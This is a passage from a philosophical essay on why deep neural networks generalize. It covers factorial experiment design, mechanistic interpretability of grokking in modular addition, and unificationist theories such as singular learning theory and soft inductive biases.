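Testing the four rival explanations together would require results for every combination of architecture, method of finding the weights, data structure and training-set size, or 16 combinations with two options for each. Small experiments of this kind are practical. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) used a factorial experiment to measure interactions in modular arithmetic, and the whole study took 960 runs.

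Every network should have zero training error. The experimenter should save each network trained by gradient descent when it first fits the data and again at the end of training, to measure how much of any advantage comes from training past the first fit.

Differences in starting weights can also distort the estimated interaction between architecture and data. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) compared a language model with a version that lacked part of its attention component, using the same random seed for both. The smaller model drew random numbers in a different order, so 53 of the 140 weight arrays that the two models shared had different starting values. Copying these values from one model to the other changed the estimated interaction from −0.69 to +0.07, which was indistinguishable from zero.

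The table gives predictions for a strong version of each explanation, in which the proposed cause is the main reason networks generalize. Each entry compares gradient descent with random sampling and applies to both training-set sizes, so the table covers all 16 cells.

| Network and data | Implicit bias | Simplicity prior | Flatness | Data structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, photographs | Gradient descent well ahead | Equal, both high | Flatter networks ahead, whichever method found them | Equal, both high |
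| Convolutional, shuffled pixels | Gradient descent well ahead | Equal, both lower | Flatter networks ahead | Equal, both much lower |
| Fully connected, photographs | Gradient descent well ahead | Equal, both lower than convolutional | Flatter networks ahead | Equal, both as high as convolutional |
| Fully connected, shuffled pixels | Same as on photographs | Same as on photographs | Same as on photographs | Same as on photographs |

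The last row is a useful check, though it can't distinguish between the explanations. If shuffling changes the fully connected networks' average accuracy by more than chance would explain, the experiment has a bug.

The experimenter should also define the terms beforehand. For example, "well ahead" could mean at least ten points and "equal" within three. The following results would then count against the explanations.

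- Implicit bias would be in trouble if sampled networks matched trained ones, especially convolutional networks on photographs, where there is most to explain.
- A lead of ten points or more for gradient descent would count against the simplicity prior, and more so if the lead didn't shrink with the larger training set. So would finding that random weights fit the training set more often in the cells where sampled networks had higher test error.
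- Flatness would fail if trained and sampled networks of the same architecture, on the same data and with equally flat minima, still had different test errors. This is a weaker test than the others, because the experimenter measures flatness and doesn't set it. Sharpness-aware minimization could serve as a third method, but it is fat-handed.
- The data-structure explanation would fail if convolutional networks did as well on shuffled pixels as on photographs. A large difference between architectures on the same photographs would also refute the strong version, and Zhang and colleagues have already found one.

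If the results matched the invented table, none of the explanations would hold in its strong form. Gradient descent's 20-point lead on photographs contradicts the simplicity prior, and its 5-point leads elsewhere are too small to support implicit bias. The drop from 90% to 50% after shuffling shows that data structure matters, but only for one architecture. The table doesn't include the measurements needed to judge flatness. The experimenter could still report that gradient descent causes a 20-point gain when the network is convolutional and neighbouring pixels are related.

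### Why large networks can't be sampled

A perfect version of this experiment is impossible for the networks people use, because random guessing would never find one that fits. The chance that random weights fit all $n$ training images is the chance of fitting the first, times the chance that a network that fits the first also fits the second, and so on. Each factor is roughly one minus the test error of guessed networks at that training-set size. Test error usually falls as the training set grows, so if it has fallen to $\epsilon$ by the last image, the overall chance is at most about

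$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

Pakman and colleagues' smallest network had a test error of 25% under random sampling after 600 MNIST images, so the chance that a randomly guessed network fits all 600 is at most about one in $10^{75}$. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, even a test error of 1% would put the chance at about one in $10^{218}$. Faster computers won't overcome these odds, so guessing is feasible only for tiny training sets, or for tasks so easy that guessed networks make almost no errors.

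Every substitute changes something else. Pakman and colleagues used binary weights in their Wang–Landau runs, and Yang and colleagues used molecular simulations to estimate volumes without drawing independent networks. Scherlis and Belrose estimate region sizes, which don't measure how well a typical interpolating solution generalizes.

Infinitely wide networks also allow a comparison between random networks and gradient descent. One of the kernels that Lee and colleagues used gives the average prediction of random networks, weighted by how well they fit the training data, and another corresponds to gradient descent. The random-network kernel usually did better on the image datasets they tried, which is the opposite of what Peleg and Hein found with small networks. But Lee's team tuned a regularizer for each kernel, so the kernels didn't have to fit the training set exactly. Averaging also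 helps by itself, since fully connected networks did as well as the kernels when the team averaged the predictions of several networks. Computing a kernel can also take a lot of GPU time, typically about 1,200 hours for the convolutional network with averaged features on all of CIFAR-10.

An experimenter could run the full design on small networks and then repeat the feasible parts on larger ones. If the Wang–Landau and infinite-width versions gave the same sign for an interaction, that result would be hard to attribute to binary weights or to infinite width, since each method has only one of those features.

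### When a share is still useful

One can reply that practitioners work with only some of the possible backgrounds. Most people who classify photographs use an architecture suited to images, so the 20 points in the first row are relevant to them, rather than the 5 points in the second. Interaction doesn't make a claim about credit false if the claim states its background.

Even Lewontin allows a narrow use of this kind. A finer version of the analysis, which separates additive genetic effects from the rest, can predict how fast selection will change a population. Choosing the best network from a pool of candidates is also selection. If architecture accounts for most of the variance in a laboratory's pool, the laboratory will probably gain more by choosing among its architectures than among its learning rates, as long as the pool stays roughly the same.

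This defence works better for some comparisons than for others. No practitioner is deciding whether to replace gradient descent with random sampling, so the 20 points matter mainly to someone who wants to know why networks generalize. An engineer choosing between two learning rates needs to know the effect of that change on her own architecture, and Lee's results show how much that effect can vary. Theorists who say that gradient descent is responsible for most of generalization usually don't specify a background, and their claim could be true of convolutional networks on photographs but false of the same networks on shuffled pixels.

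## Whether reverse-engineered circuits explain generalization

Mechanists want to know how a trained network processes inputs it has never seen. Test accuracies for every combination of optimizer, architecture and data would show which changes matter, but not how the network does this. For a few small networks, researchers have worked out the process in enough detail to show why the network gets new inputs right.

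### What a mechanism has to contain

Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), applies Machamer, Darden and Craver's account of mechanisms to deep networks. A mechanistic explanation describes a phenomenon, the parts of the system, what those parts do, and how their activities are organized to produce the phenomenon. If the phenomenon is that a convolutional network labels a photograph "cat", the parts are its filters and layers. Their activities include sliding filters across the image, setting negative values to zero, and merging neighbouring outputs. The organization is the order of these steps, which takes the network from edges to shapes to a label. Rabiza adds that single neurons often make poor parts, because it is hard to tell from one neuron's arithmetic what the neuron contributes. Researchers therefore look for circuits, subsets of a network's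 components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

Craver proposed a test, mutual manipulability, for which parts of a system belong to a mechanism. Interfering with the part must change the phenomenon, and producing the phenomenon must change what the part does. Damaging a mouse's hippocampus makes the mouse worse at navigating a maze, and putting a mouse in a maze changes the activity of its hippocampus, so the hippocampus meets both conditions. With a network, a researcher can disable a unit and see whether the answers change, then change the input and see whether the unit responds. As with genes, the test can miss a part that has a backup.

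### A network that adds by rotation

The clearest example is a small transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). They trained it with weight decay on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The network fitted its training pairs early but reached nearly 100% test accuracy only after about 10,000 epochs, a delay known as grokking.

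The finished network places the numbers from 0 to 112 around a circle and adds by rotating. It converts each input number $a$ into $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency, so that going from one number to the next takes $k/113$ of a turn. The attention and hidden layers then combine the two inputs:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

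$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The output weights use a similar identity to give each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct, because $a+b-c$ is then a multiple of 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns.

For 60 + 70 the sum is 130 and the correct answer is 17. At frequency 14, 17 scores 1, but 9 and 25 both score 0.998, because each is eight steps from 17 and eight steps of 14/113 of a turn come to 112/113 of a turn. A small error could therefore put either of them ahead of 17, so the network adds up the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If it weighted them equally, 17 would total 5, 9 and 25 would total about 1.4, and no wrong answer would exceed 2.6.

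These totals depend only on the remainder when $a+b-c$ is divided by 113, so checking 113 remainders covers all 12,769 pairs, including the roughly 8,900 that the network never saw in training. In a lookup table, by contrast, the entry for 60 + 70 does not affect the answer to 61 + 70. The circuit therefore explains why the network answers unseen pairs correctly, provided that the description of its computation is accurate.

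### Testing the description

Nanda's team checked the description by replacing or removing parts of the trained network, which is called ablation. Of the network's 512 hidden neurons, 433 closely follow a formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

| Change to the finished network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions of hidden-layer activity that the five frequencies use | 0.00000012 |
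| Remove those ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

Giving all 113 answers the same probability would give a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions the network does worse than guessing. Removing everything else halves the loss, which suggests that the rest of the network only adds noise.

The five frequencies pass Craver's test. Removing any one of them from the output raises the loss, and when the input numbers change, the neurons' activity rises and falls in regular waves. One attention link, from the answer position to itself, fails the test because removing it does not affect performance. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found the same algorithm in a recurrent network, which takes its inputs one at a time, and intervened on the weights to confirm that the frequencies matter for accuracy.

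Nanda and colleagues also used the description to track training. One measure is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept. Another is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, which shows how much the network still relies on memorized answers.

| Epochs | Loss on training pairs without the five frequencies | Loss with only the five frequencies | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
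| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

In the first period, the network memorizes. In the second, the addition circuit forms and replaces memorization in answering the training pairs, although test loss hardly moves. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorized answers, which corrupts the circuit's answers on new pairs until weight decay has removed most of it. Test accuracy therefore jumps late, even though the network has been changing gradually.

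These measures depend on the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues read off the finished network, so nobody could have used the measures during that run to predict the jump. The team says it has no general way to predict when such a jump will happen.

### Why training produced this circuit

The addition circuit explains how this network gets unseen pairs right, but not why training produced it rather than a lookup table, which would fit the training pairs equally well. Describing a lookup table would likewise explain why a network that memorized fails on new pairs. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) presents the work of Nanda's team as showing both how networks learn algorithms and how they run them. The team's measures do show the order of events in training, but not why they happen in that order.

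In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation of why training moves from a memorizing circuit to a generalizing one. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores for the right answers from weights with a small norm. Larger scores keep lowering the loss even after the network fits every training example, but they usually require larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. Suppose a memorizing circuit needs a norm of 30 to reach a certain score and a generalizing circuit needs 20. The penalty grows with the square of the norm, so it is 900 for the first circuit and 400 for the second. Gradient descent with weight decay will therefore gradually shift to the generalizing circuit, which reaches the same score with a smaller penalty.

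The delay also requires the generalizing circuit to be slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two hard-coded lookup tables, one right on all pairs and one right only on the training pairs, whose strengths gradient descent could adjust. The simulation grokked when the generalizing table was both more efficient and slower to learn. It never generalized when that table was less efficient, and it generalized without delay when gradient descent learned both tables at the same speed.

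The account predicts a critical training set size above which the generalizing circuit becomes more efficient than the memorizing one. A memorizing circuit has to store something new for almost every added example, so its norm must grow with the data, while an addition circuit already handles the new examples. The strength of weight decay shouldn't change this critical size, because the penalty applies to both circuits.

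Varma's team tested this on addition modulo 113. To measure the norm needed for memorizing, they trained networks on random labels, as Zhang and colleagues had done with photographs. As the training set grew, these networks needed a larger norm to reach the same score. Networks that relied almost entirely on the addition circuit needed the same norm regardless of training set size.

In another experiment, they trained networks on all the pairs until they added perfectly, then continued training on only a subset. If the subset was small enough, test accuracy fell almost to zero, a reversal they named ungrokking. The change was abrupt and came at nearly the same subset size for every strength of weight decay. This is a clean intervention because the second phase of training differs only in having fewer examples. The result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that training stays at whatever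 solution it has found, since the networks still fitted every remaining example when the second phase began.

The account also allowed for networks near the threshold to end up using a mixture of both circuits. The team trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs each, and at least six finished with middling test accuracy, 83% in one case. This is weaker support because the theory didn't require such mixtures.

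The experiments don't isolate efficiency as the cause. Varma's team changed the amount of data and estimated efficiency in separate networks, assuming that one circuit accounted for each network's whole norm. Memorizing real sums may also take a smaller norm than memorizing random labels, because $a+b$ equals $b+a$. Efficiency varied widely between random seeds, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than some generalizing ones.

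Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their account is its reliance on weight decay. Other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay, though it takes longer and is harder to produce. Varma and colleagues suggest that an implicit bias of gradient descent may have a similar effect that adds to that of weight decay. They also hope their account will help explain why networks that can memorize random labels generalize anyway. But the CIFAR-10 networks in the randomization experiments generalized without weight decay, so the implicit bias would have to explain that case alone. The account also doesn't explain why generalizing circuits take longer to learn.

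### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on addition modulo 59. Some networks used the rotation method, which the team calls the Clock, and others used the Pizza, which averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles.

A clock face shows how a network can add numbers by averaging them. The point halfway between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the point halfway between 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4 on a clock. The numbers 10 and 6 also add up to 4, but their midpoint lies in the direction of 8, exactly opposite 2. Every pair with this sum has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8, so a network can find the sum by finding the line. The method fails for opposite numbers, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums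 differ.

For one circle, the Pizza gives the answer $c$ a score of about

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first is close to zero when the two numbers are nearly opposite on the circle, so the right answer's lead becomes too small to be reliable. A Pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8% with only one circle kept and was 91.4% with three, while a Clock network with three circles scored 100%. Both networks scored 100% when intact, the Pizza network because its circles fail on different pairs.

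Zhong's team could also choose which method a network learned by adjusting a setting that blends ordinary attention with a constant. At zero, every input gets the same attention. Networks with strong attention learned the Clock and networks with weak attention learned the Pizza. The boundary was fairly sharp, and it moved towards stronger attention as networks became wider. The Clock has to multiply its two inputs, which attention can do, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which the hidden units compute easily.

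Both methods generalize perfectly because they give the right answer the highest score for every pair, trained on or not. The Pizza method's extra factor doesn't change which answer scores highest, since it is never negative, is the same for every candidate answer, and is never exactly zero when the modulus is odd. Neither method explains why one network does better on unseen pairs than another, but the property they share explains why either network generalizes. That explanation doesn't require knowing which method a network uses, though editing the network's weights does.

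Many of their networks used neither method. Among one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy, only about 34% arranged the numbers in circles, and the figures for two, three and four layers were about 10%, 12% and 6%. The rest arranged the numbers in lines or more complicated curves, most of which the team left for later study. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) claims in its title that a single algorithm underlies this variety. Extending the analysis to other tasks is harder still. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that not every modular operation has an algorithm that someone can write down.

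### Which circuit is the right one

The rule "add the numbers and take the remainder" predicts every answer of both a Clock network and a Pizza network, but it doesn't describe how either one works. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) therefore distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activity, layer by layer. Nanda's team tested explanatory faithfulness when they replaced neurons with formulas.

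Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as valid in this field if it is about the network itself rather than a larger software system that contains it, refers to real things in the network, traces the causes from input to output without gaps, and is falsifiable. They give circuit efficiency as an example that fails the condition about real things, because it relies on a hypothesized quantity. Nanda's description of the addition circuit comes close to meeting all four conditions.

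That judgement seems too harsh. Anyone can measure the norm of a network's weights and the size of its scores, and the theory made risky predictions that came true. The criticism is stronger for a network that contains both circuits, because dividing its norm between them requires an assumption. But the four conditions suit explanations of how a finished network works, while the efficiency account is about why training favours one circuit.

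Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that each network has a single ideal explanation for researchers to approach. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual standards lead to a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit, run each one alone, and search for logic gates that matched the activity of its units.

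The researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for parts of the network that behaved like the algorithms' steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. When they widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

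The problem arises partly because XOR has only four input combinations, so an interpretation has few facts to match. Adding more tasks reduced the number of interpretations, up to four tasks. The description of the addition circuit had to fit hundreds of neurons over 12,769 input pairs, which rules out far more alternatives. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. In their view, anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large networks has to show it.

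How much rival circuits harm an explanation of generalization depends on whether they agree about new inputs. If two descriptions both imply that the network adds every pair correctly, choosing between them doesn't affect the explanation of its test accuracy. But two circuits that match the network only on the inputs that were checked could disagree on others, and then at least one would be wrong about how the network treats those inputs. Having several working circuits in one network also weakens Craver's test, because one circuit can back up another.

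### Turning a circuit into a guarantee

The calculation with 113 remainders proves that the ideal addition algorithm is always right. But the five waves account for only 95% of the variation in the trained network's scores, so a proof about the network itself would also have to bound the errors that the other 5% could cause.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, attempted such proofs for an easier task, finding the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 small transformers with one attention head, which on average gave the right answer for 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to. If the two largest numbers are 41 and 40, 41 gets about 77% of the attention the two receive,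 so the model outputs 41.

The team wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies, each of which calculates a minimum accuracy from the weights. The table shows three of them.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the circuit description throughout | 2 million | 70.2% |

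Running the network on every sequence gives the best guarantee but explains nothing, much as testing a network on held-out images gives a tight bound without explaining its accuracy. The shorter proofs depend on understanding the circuit, because knowing that the head copies the number it attends to most is what makes it possible to skip so many cases. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require and provide more understanding, and that more faithful descriptions of the network led to tighter guarantees.

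The gap between 70.2% and 99.9% shows how much the description leaves out. The parts of the weights it doesn't cover look like noise. Without knowing how the noise combines, a proof must allow for the worst case at every step and add up the resulting errors, which mostly cancel in practice. Some proofs of similar length that treated the noise more crudely guaranteed only 0.0003%, which is as useless as a vacuous generalization bound.

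### Circuits in larger networks

Few networks have a circuit description this complete. Nanda and colleagues say that theirs took considerable manual effort and that their measures of progress apply only to small networks on one task. In language models, researchers have mostly described circuits for single behaviours. For example, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small, an early language model, picks the right name to end a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Nguyen (2026) points out in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that mathematics and code specify a network completely, so the difficulty of understanding the system limits prediction more than a mismatch between theory and reality does.

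Varma and colleagues expect the efficiency of circuits and the speed at which they are learned to matter in realistic settings too, but in a less clear-cut way. In modular addition, test accuracy jumps because there is one cluster of memorizing circuits and one of generalizing circuits, with nothing in between. A language model needs circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and these probably differ widely in both efficiency and speed of learning.

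Better tools for finding circuits would not be enough to explain generalization on photographs. Proving that the addition circuit gets unseen pairs right required a definition of the right answer as well as a description of the circuit, and nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a cat. Suppose someone traced a classifier's answer "cat" to a circuit that detects pointed ears and fur. The circuit would work on new photographs only if those features kept appearing with cats and not with foxes, and examining the network cannot establish that. Explaining the classifier's test accuracy would therefore require studying the photographs as well.

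## Whether unifying many phenomena is a mark of the right theory

A circuit description explains one network on one task. Many theorists want an account that covers most networks and tasks, and they treat breadth as a sign that a theory is right. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* lists several such demands. One explanation should cover memorization and generalization, early stopping and training to convergence, and classification and regression. It should also apply to real networks, without compressing them or making them infinitely wide. Compression bounds and infinite-width theories don't meet this last demand. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether breadth makes something an explanation.

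### Fewer assumptions, fewer patterns

Michael Friedman's 1974 account starts from the kinetic theory of gases. Scientists once had separate laws for how a gas's pressure changes with its volume, how fast it leaks through a small hole and how much heat it takes to warm it. If gases consist of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics, all three laws follow. We still have to accept the laws of mechanics without explanation, but we accept fewer independent laws than before. Friedman held that understanding consists in this reduction.

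Counting independent assumptions is hard because anyone can join two laws with "and" and call the result one law. Friedman counted two claims separately if someone could have good evidence for one without having it for the other. Philip Kitcher replied in 1976 that the resulting definition excludes ordinary explanations that combine several independent laws, such as the derivation of how an insulated gas cools as it expands.

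Kitcher instead counts patterns of argument, which are arguments with blanks to fill in. A good set of patterns is small, yields many conclusions and is stringent, meaning that it restricts what may go in the blanks. He required stringency to rule out patterns such as this one: God wants it to be the case that ___; whatever God wants to be the case is the case; therefore ___. Because the blank accepts any sentence, this one pattern yields every truth, and it would do so even if the truths were different.

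Many explanations of generalization share a pattern too:

1. Method M fits the training data D.
2. Among the solutions that fit D, M prefers those with property P.
3. Solutions with property P do well on new data.
4. So M does well on new data.

The pattern is stringent only if P, like a usable measure of simplicity, has a definition that doesn't mention test results.

Stringency doesn't rule out every superficial unification. One equation describes both a weight bouncing on a spring and a current oscillating in a circuit, but the two have different causes. The direction of explanation also remains a problem, because Kitcher's answer to the flagpole case doesn't help when an astronomer derives the planets' present positions from their future ones.

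Four recent theories or programmes aim to explain many phenomena: Wilson's soft inductive biases, singular learning theory, the theory in Litman and Guo's *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026), and a programme called learning mechanics. The table lists what their proponents derive or hope to derive.

| Theory | Phenomena | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Soft inductive biases | Harmless fitting of noise, double descent, the success of overparameterized models | A flexible model that prefers some fits to others |
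| Singular learning theory | How overparameterized models can generalize, sudden changes during training | The shape of the loss around its best solutions |
| Litman and Guo's theory | Harmless fitting of noise, double descent, implicit bias, grokking | Which of its outputs a network can change by training |
| Learning mechanics | Training, internal representations, final weights and performance | Architecture, data, task and learning rule |

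### Soft inductive biases

To avoid overfitting, Wilson recommends discouraging complicated solutions rather than forbidding them. For example, a polynomial with terms up to $x^{15}$ can be fitted with a penalty of $\gamma^j w_j^2$ on the coefficient $w_j$ of each $x^j$. With $\gamma = 10$, among curves through (0,0) and (1,1), the penalty is 10 for $y=x$, 100 for $y=x^2$ and 100,000 for $y=x^5$. The curve through these points with the smallest penalty puts 90% of its weight on the linear term. The higher powers remain available if they are needed to fit the data.

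In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, this penalized polynomial matched or outperformed both a quadratic and an unpenalized 15th-order polynomial across three target functions and a range of training set sizes. A 150th-order version fit structured data reasonably well and could also fit pure noise perfectly. A Gaussian process, a kernel method, fit partly corrupted CIFAR-10 labels exactly and still did reasonably well on new images. A linear model with random features showed double descent.

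These results are useful because, if linear models and deep networks both fit noise without much harm, depth can't be what makes fitting noise harmless. They also limit what the theory can explain, since a preference that linear models share can't account for a deep network doing better than a linear model. Wilson accepts this and names representation learning as one way deep networks differ.

How strict the account is depends on who specifies the preference. A well-known textbook by Christopher Bishop reports that a Bayesian measure of fit favours polynomials of medium order. Wilson traces this to a prior that treats all coefficients alike, and argues that a prior that penalizes higher powers more could favour an arbitrarily high order. With polynomials, then, the modeller's choice of preference determines the conclusion. Nobody writes down a network's preference, so researchers have to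 discover it. Wilson proposes compressibility, which they can measure from the size of the file that stores the trained network. This limits what the preference can be, although the bound that uses compressibility has the weaknesses of other bounds.

One of Wilson's examples could become a test. A convolutional network is designed so that shifting the input image shifts the output correspondingly, but sampling errors in its layers partly break this rule. Trained vision transformers don't have the rule built in, yet they can follow it more closely. Wilson attributes this to a soft preference for compression. If he is right, transformers trained on images without this regularity, such as photographs with shuffled pixels, should not learn the rule.

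### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory treats a model as a Bayesian learner, which gives every setting of the weights a probability and updates it on the data. The central quantity measures how much room there is around a solution. If the loss is $w^2$, the weights with loss below $\epsilon$ fill an interval whose length shrinks as $\epsilon^{1/2}$. If the loss is $w^6$, the interval shrinks only as $\epsilon^{1/6}$. The exponent is the learning coefficient $\lambda$. An ordinary model with $d$ weights has $\lambda = d/2$, and redundant weights lower it. With enough data, solutions with low $\lambda$ hold nearly all the probability, and the expected error of a randomly drawn solution is roughly

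$$L_0 + \frac{\lambda + \nu}{n}$$

where $L_0$ is roughly the loss of the best solution, $n$ is the number of examples and $\nu$ measures how much the probable solutions vary.

The theorems hold for any model whose loss is smooth enough, and they need only weak assumptions about the prior. Joar Skalse argued in 2023, in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, that this generality is why the theory can't explain generalization. His example is a polynomial model with 15 weights and one data point, (1,1), for which he claims that the theory favours $x^4$ over the constant 1. The example doesn't seem to work as stated. The first weight is the constant term, so changing it always changes the prediction at $x=1$, and every perfect fit then has the same coefficient of 1/2. But a model with a single weight makes his point:

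$$f(x) = w^3 + (1-w^3)\,x^4$$

Every value of $w$ fits the data point. Setting $w=0$ gives $x^4$, and $w=1$ gives the constant 1. With more data, the loss near $w=0$ would rise in proportion to $w^6$ if the true function were $x^4$, while the loss near $w=1$ would rise in proportion to $(w-1)^2$ if the true function were the constant. The more complicated function, $x^4$, therefore has the lower coefficient. At $x=0$, $x^4$ predicts 0 and the constant predicts 1. If we draw $w$ uniformly between −1 and 1, about 46% of draws give a prediction within 0.1 of 0 at that point, and fewer than 2% give one within 0.1 of 1.

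The theory applies to both this model and neural networks, so its general theorems cannot imply that a low coefficient goes with a simple function or with good predictions on realistic tasks. Skalse thinks that generalization depends on the prior and on which functions the weights map to, and that the theory leaves out both. This is slightly overstated, since $\lambda$ depends on that mapping, but the general theorems don't give the value of $\lambda$ for the networks people use.

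Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, largely agreed in the comments. He thought the theory came close to explaining how overparameterized models can generalize at all, subject to several assumptions that still needed checking, but gave no deep reason why neural networks in fact do. In the philosophers' terms, that makes it a how-possibly explanation. Murfet also claimed that the theory turns the question of why neural networks generalize into the sharper question of why they have low $L_0$, $\lambda$ and $\nu$ on natural data. Skalse accepted that this was a non-trivial step but expected more from studying which functions random weights produce.

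### Signal channels and reservoirs

Litman and Guo work with a network's outputs instead of its weights. Suppose a linear model sees the input (1,2) twice, once with label 5 and once with label 7. It must give both copies the same prediction, so training ends at 6 and leaves errors of +1 and −1. The difference between the two predictions is a direction in which training never reduces the loss. Litman and Guo call such directions the reservoir and the rest the signal channel. They prove that error left in the reservoir has no effect on predictions for new inputs. In this example, those predictions depend only on the average label.

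Litman and Guo also prove that, under squared loss, the movement of the training outputs exactly determines the movement of the test outputs. For a linear model whose only training input is (1,2), the prediction for a new input (2,1) always moves by 0.8 for every unit that the training prediction moves. But with a target of 5, the final prediction for the new input is 4 if the weights start at (0,0) and 8.2 if they start at (3, −1). The equation doesn't determine whether either is correct, because that depends on the true rule, which enters their formula as a separate term.

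This equation also doesn't establish a direction of explanation. Training and test outputs move together because both depend on the same weights, so we could equally well calculate the training movement from the test movement. A barometer reading and a storm are similarly related, since both depend on air pressure.

The reservoir has a more basic problem as an explanation of the original puzzle. By definition, training doesn't change error in the reservoir, so a network that fits every training label exactly has no error there. If some of those labels were noise, the network has absorbed all of that noise into the signal channel, yet Litman and Guo place the harmless fitting of noise in the reservoir. Including near-zero directions doesn't help under squared loss, because their formula gives a fully fitted direction the largest possible value. The reservoir seems better suited to networks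 that stop short of a perfect fit.

They make a different argument about noise in the signal channel. A genuine pattern pushes the weights the same way at every step of SGD, while noise pushes them back and forth and partly cancels. The proof assumes, among other things, that replacing a couple of training examples barely changes the relevant part of the gradient, which is close to assuming that the network isn't memorizing. The proof's upper bound on this noise shrinks as batches grow, so it can't explain Keskar's finding that networks trained with large batches do worse, though an upper bound doesn't contradict that finding either.

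Litman and Guo present their theory as one for networks that learn features, but their claim that it covers everything from double descent to grokking depends heavily on a special case in which the features stay fixed. Their four-way scheme can also fit any outcome, since signal and noise can each sit in either the channel or the reservoir. It could serve as a stringent pattern only if one could sort signal from noise without already knowing the true rule.

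Their training method comes closer to doing this. It updates a weight only when the square of its average gradient over a batch exceeds the variance of that gradient divided by one less than the batch size. In a batch of 101 examples with an average gradient of 0.1, the variance must be below 1. They report that this rule made grokking five times faster. Anyone can test the rule by switching it on and off, but a success would support the idea that inconsistent gradients cause memorization without testing the reservoir.

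### Learning mechanics

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, by Jamie Simon and thirteen co-authors, describes a theory that they expect to emerge and propose to model on physics, with solvable cases, simplifying limits, and empirical laws like Kepler's or Boyle's. Their first requirement is much like Friedman's. Researchers may assume things about weights or performance for now, but should eventually derive them from the architecture, the data, the task and the learning rule. They also prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to worst-case guarantees, so their claims can be proved wrong in ways that a vacuous bound can't.

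So far the programme has several patterns of argument that nobody has joined together. Deep linear networks leave out nonlinear units, and fixed kernels leave out feature learning. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats deep learning theory as "a family of partially overlapping explanatory programs", each with its own assumptions. On that view, a theorem about kernels may explain why very wide networks train successfully without explaining the features of narrower ones. The resemblance to physics doesn't close these gaps, just as the resemblance between the spring and the circuit doesn't give them the same causes.

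The programme also brings out a problem for Kitcher. One pattern is to fill in the architecture, starting weights, data, loss and update rule, apply the update rule until training stops, and run the result on new images. This single pattern yields the accuracy of every network anyone has trained, and its blanks are tightly restricted. By Kitcher's criteria it should be an excellent explanation of generalization, yet people who have run this code are still puzzled by generalization. Simon and his co-authors recognize that full detail isn't what they want, and compare it to a map as large as the territory. They ask for a theory that gives up detail to gain insight, which requires a way to tell which details can safely be left out.

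### Explaining by showing what doesn't matter

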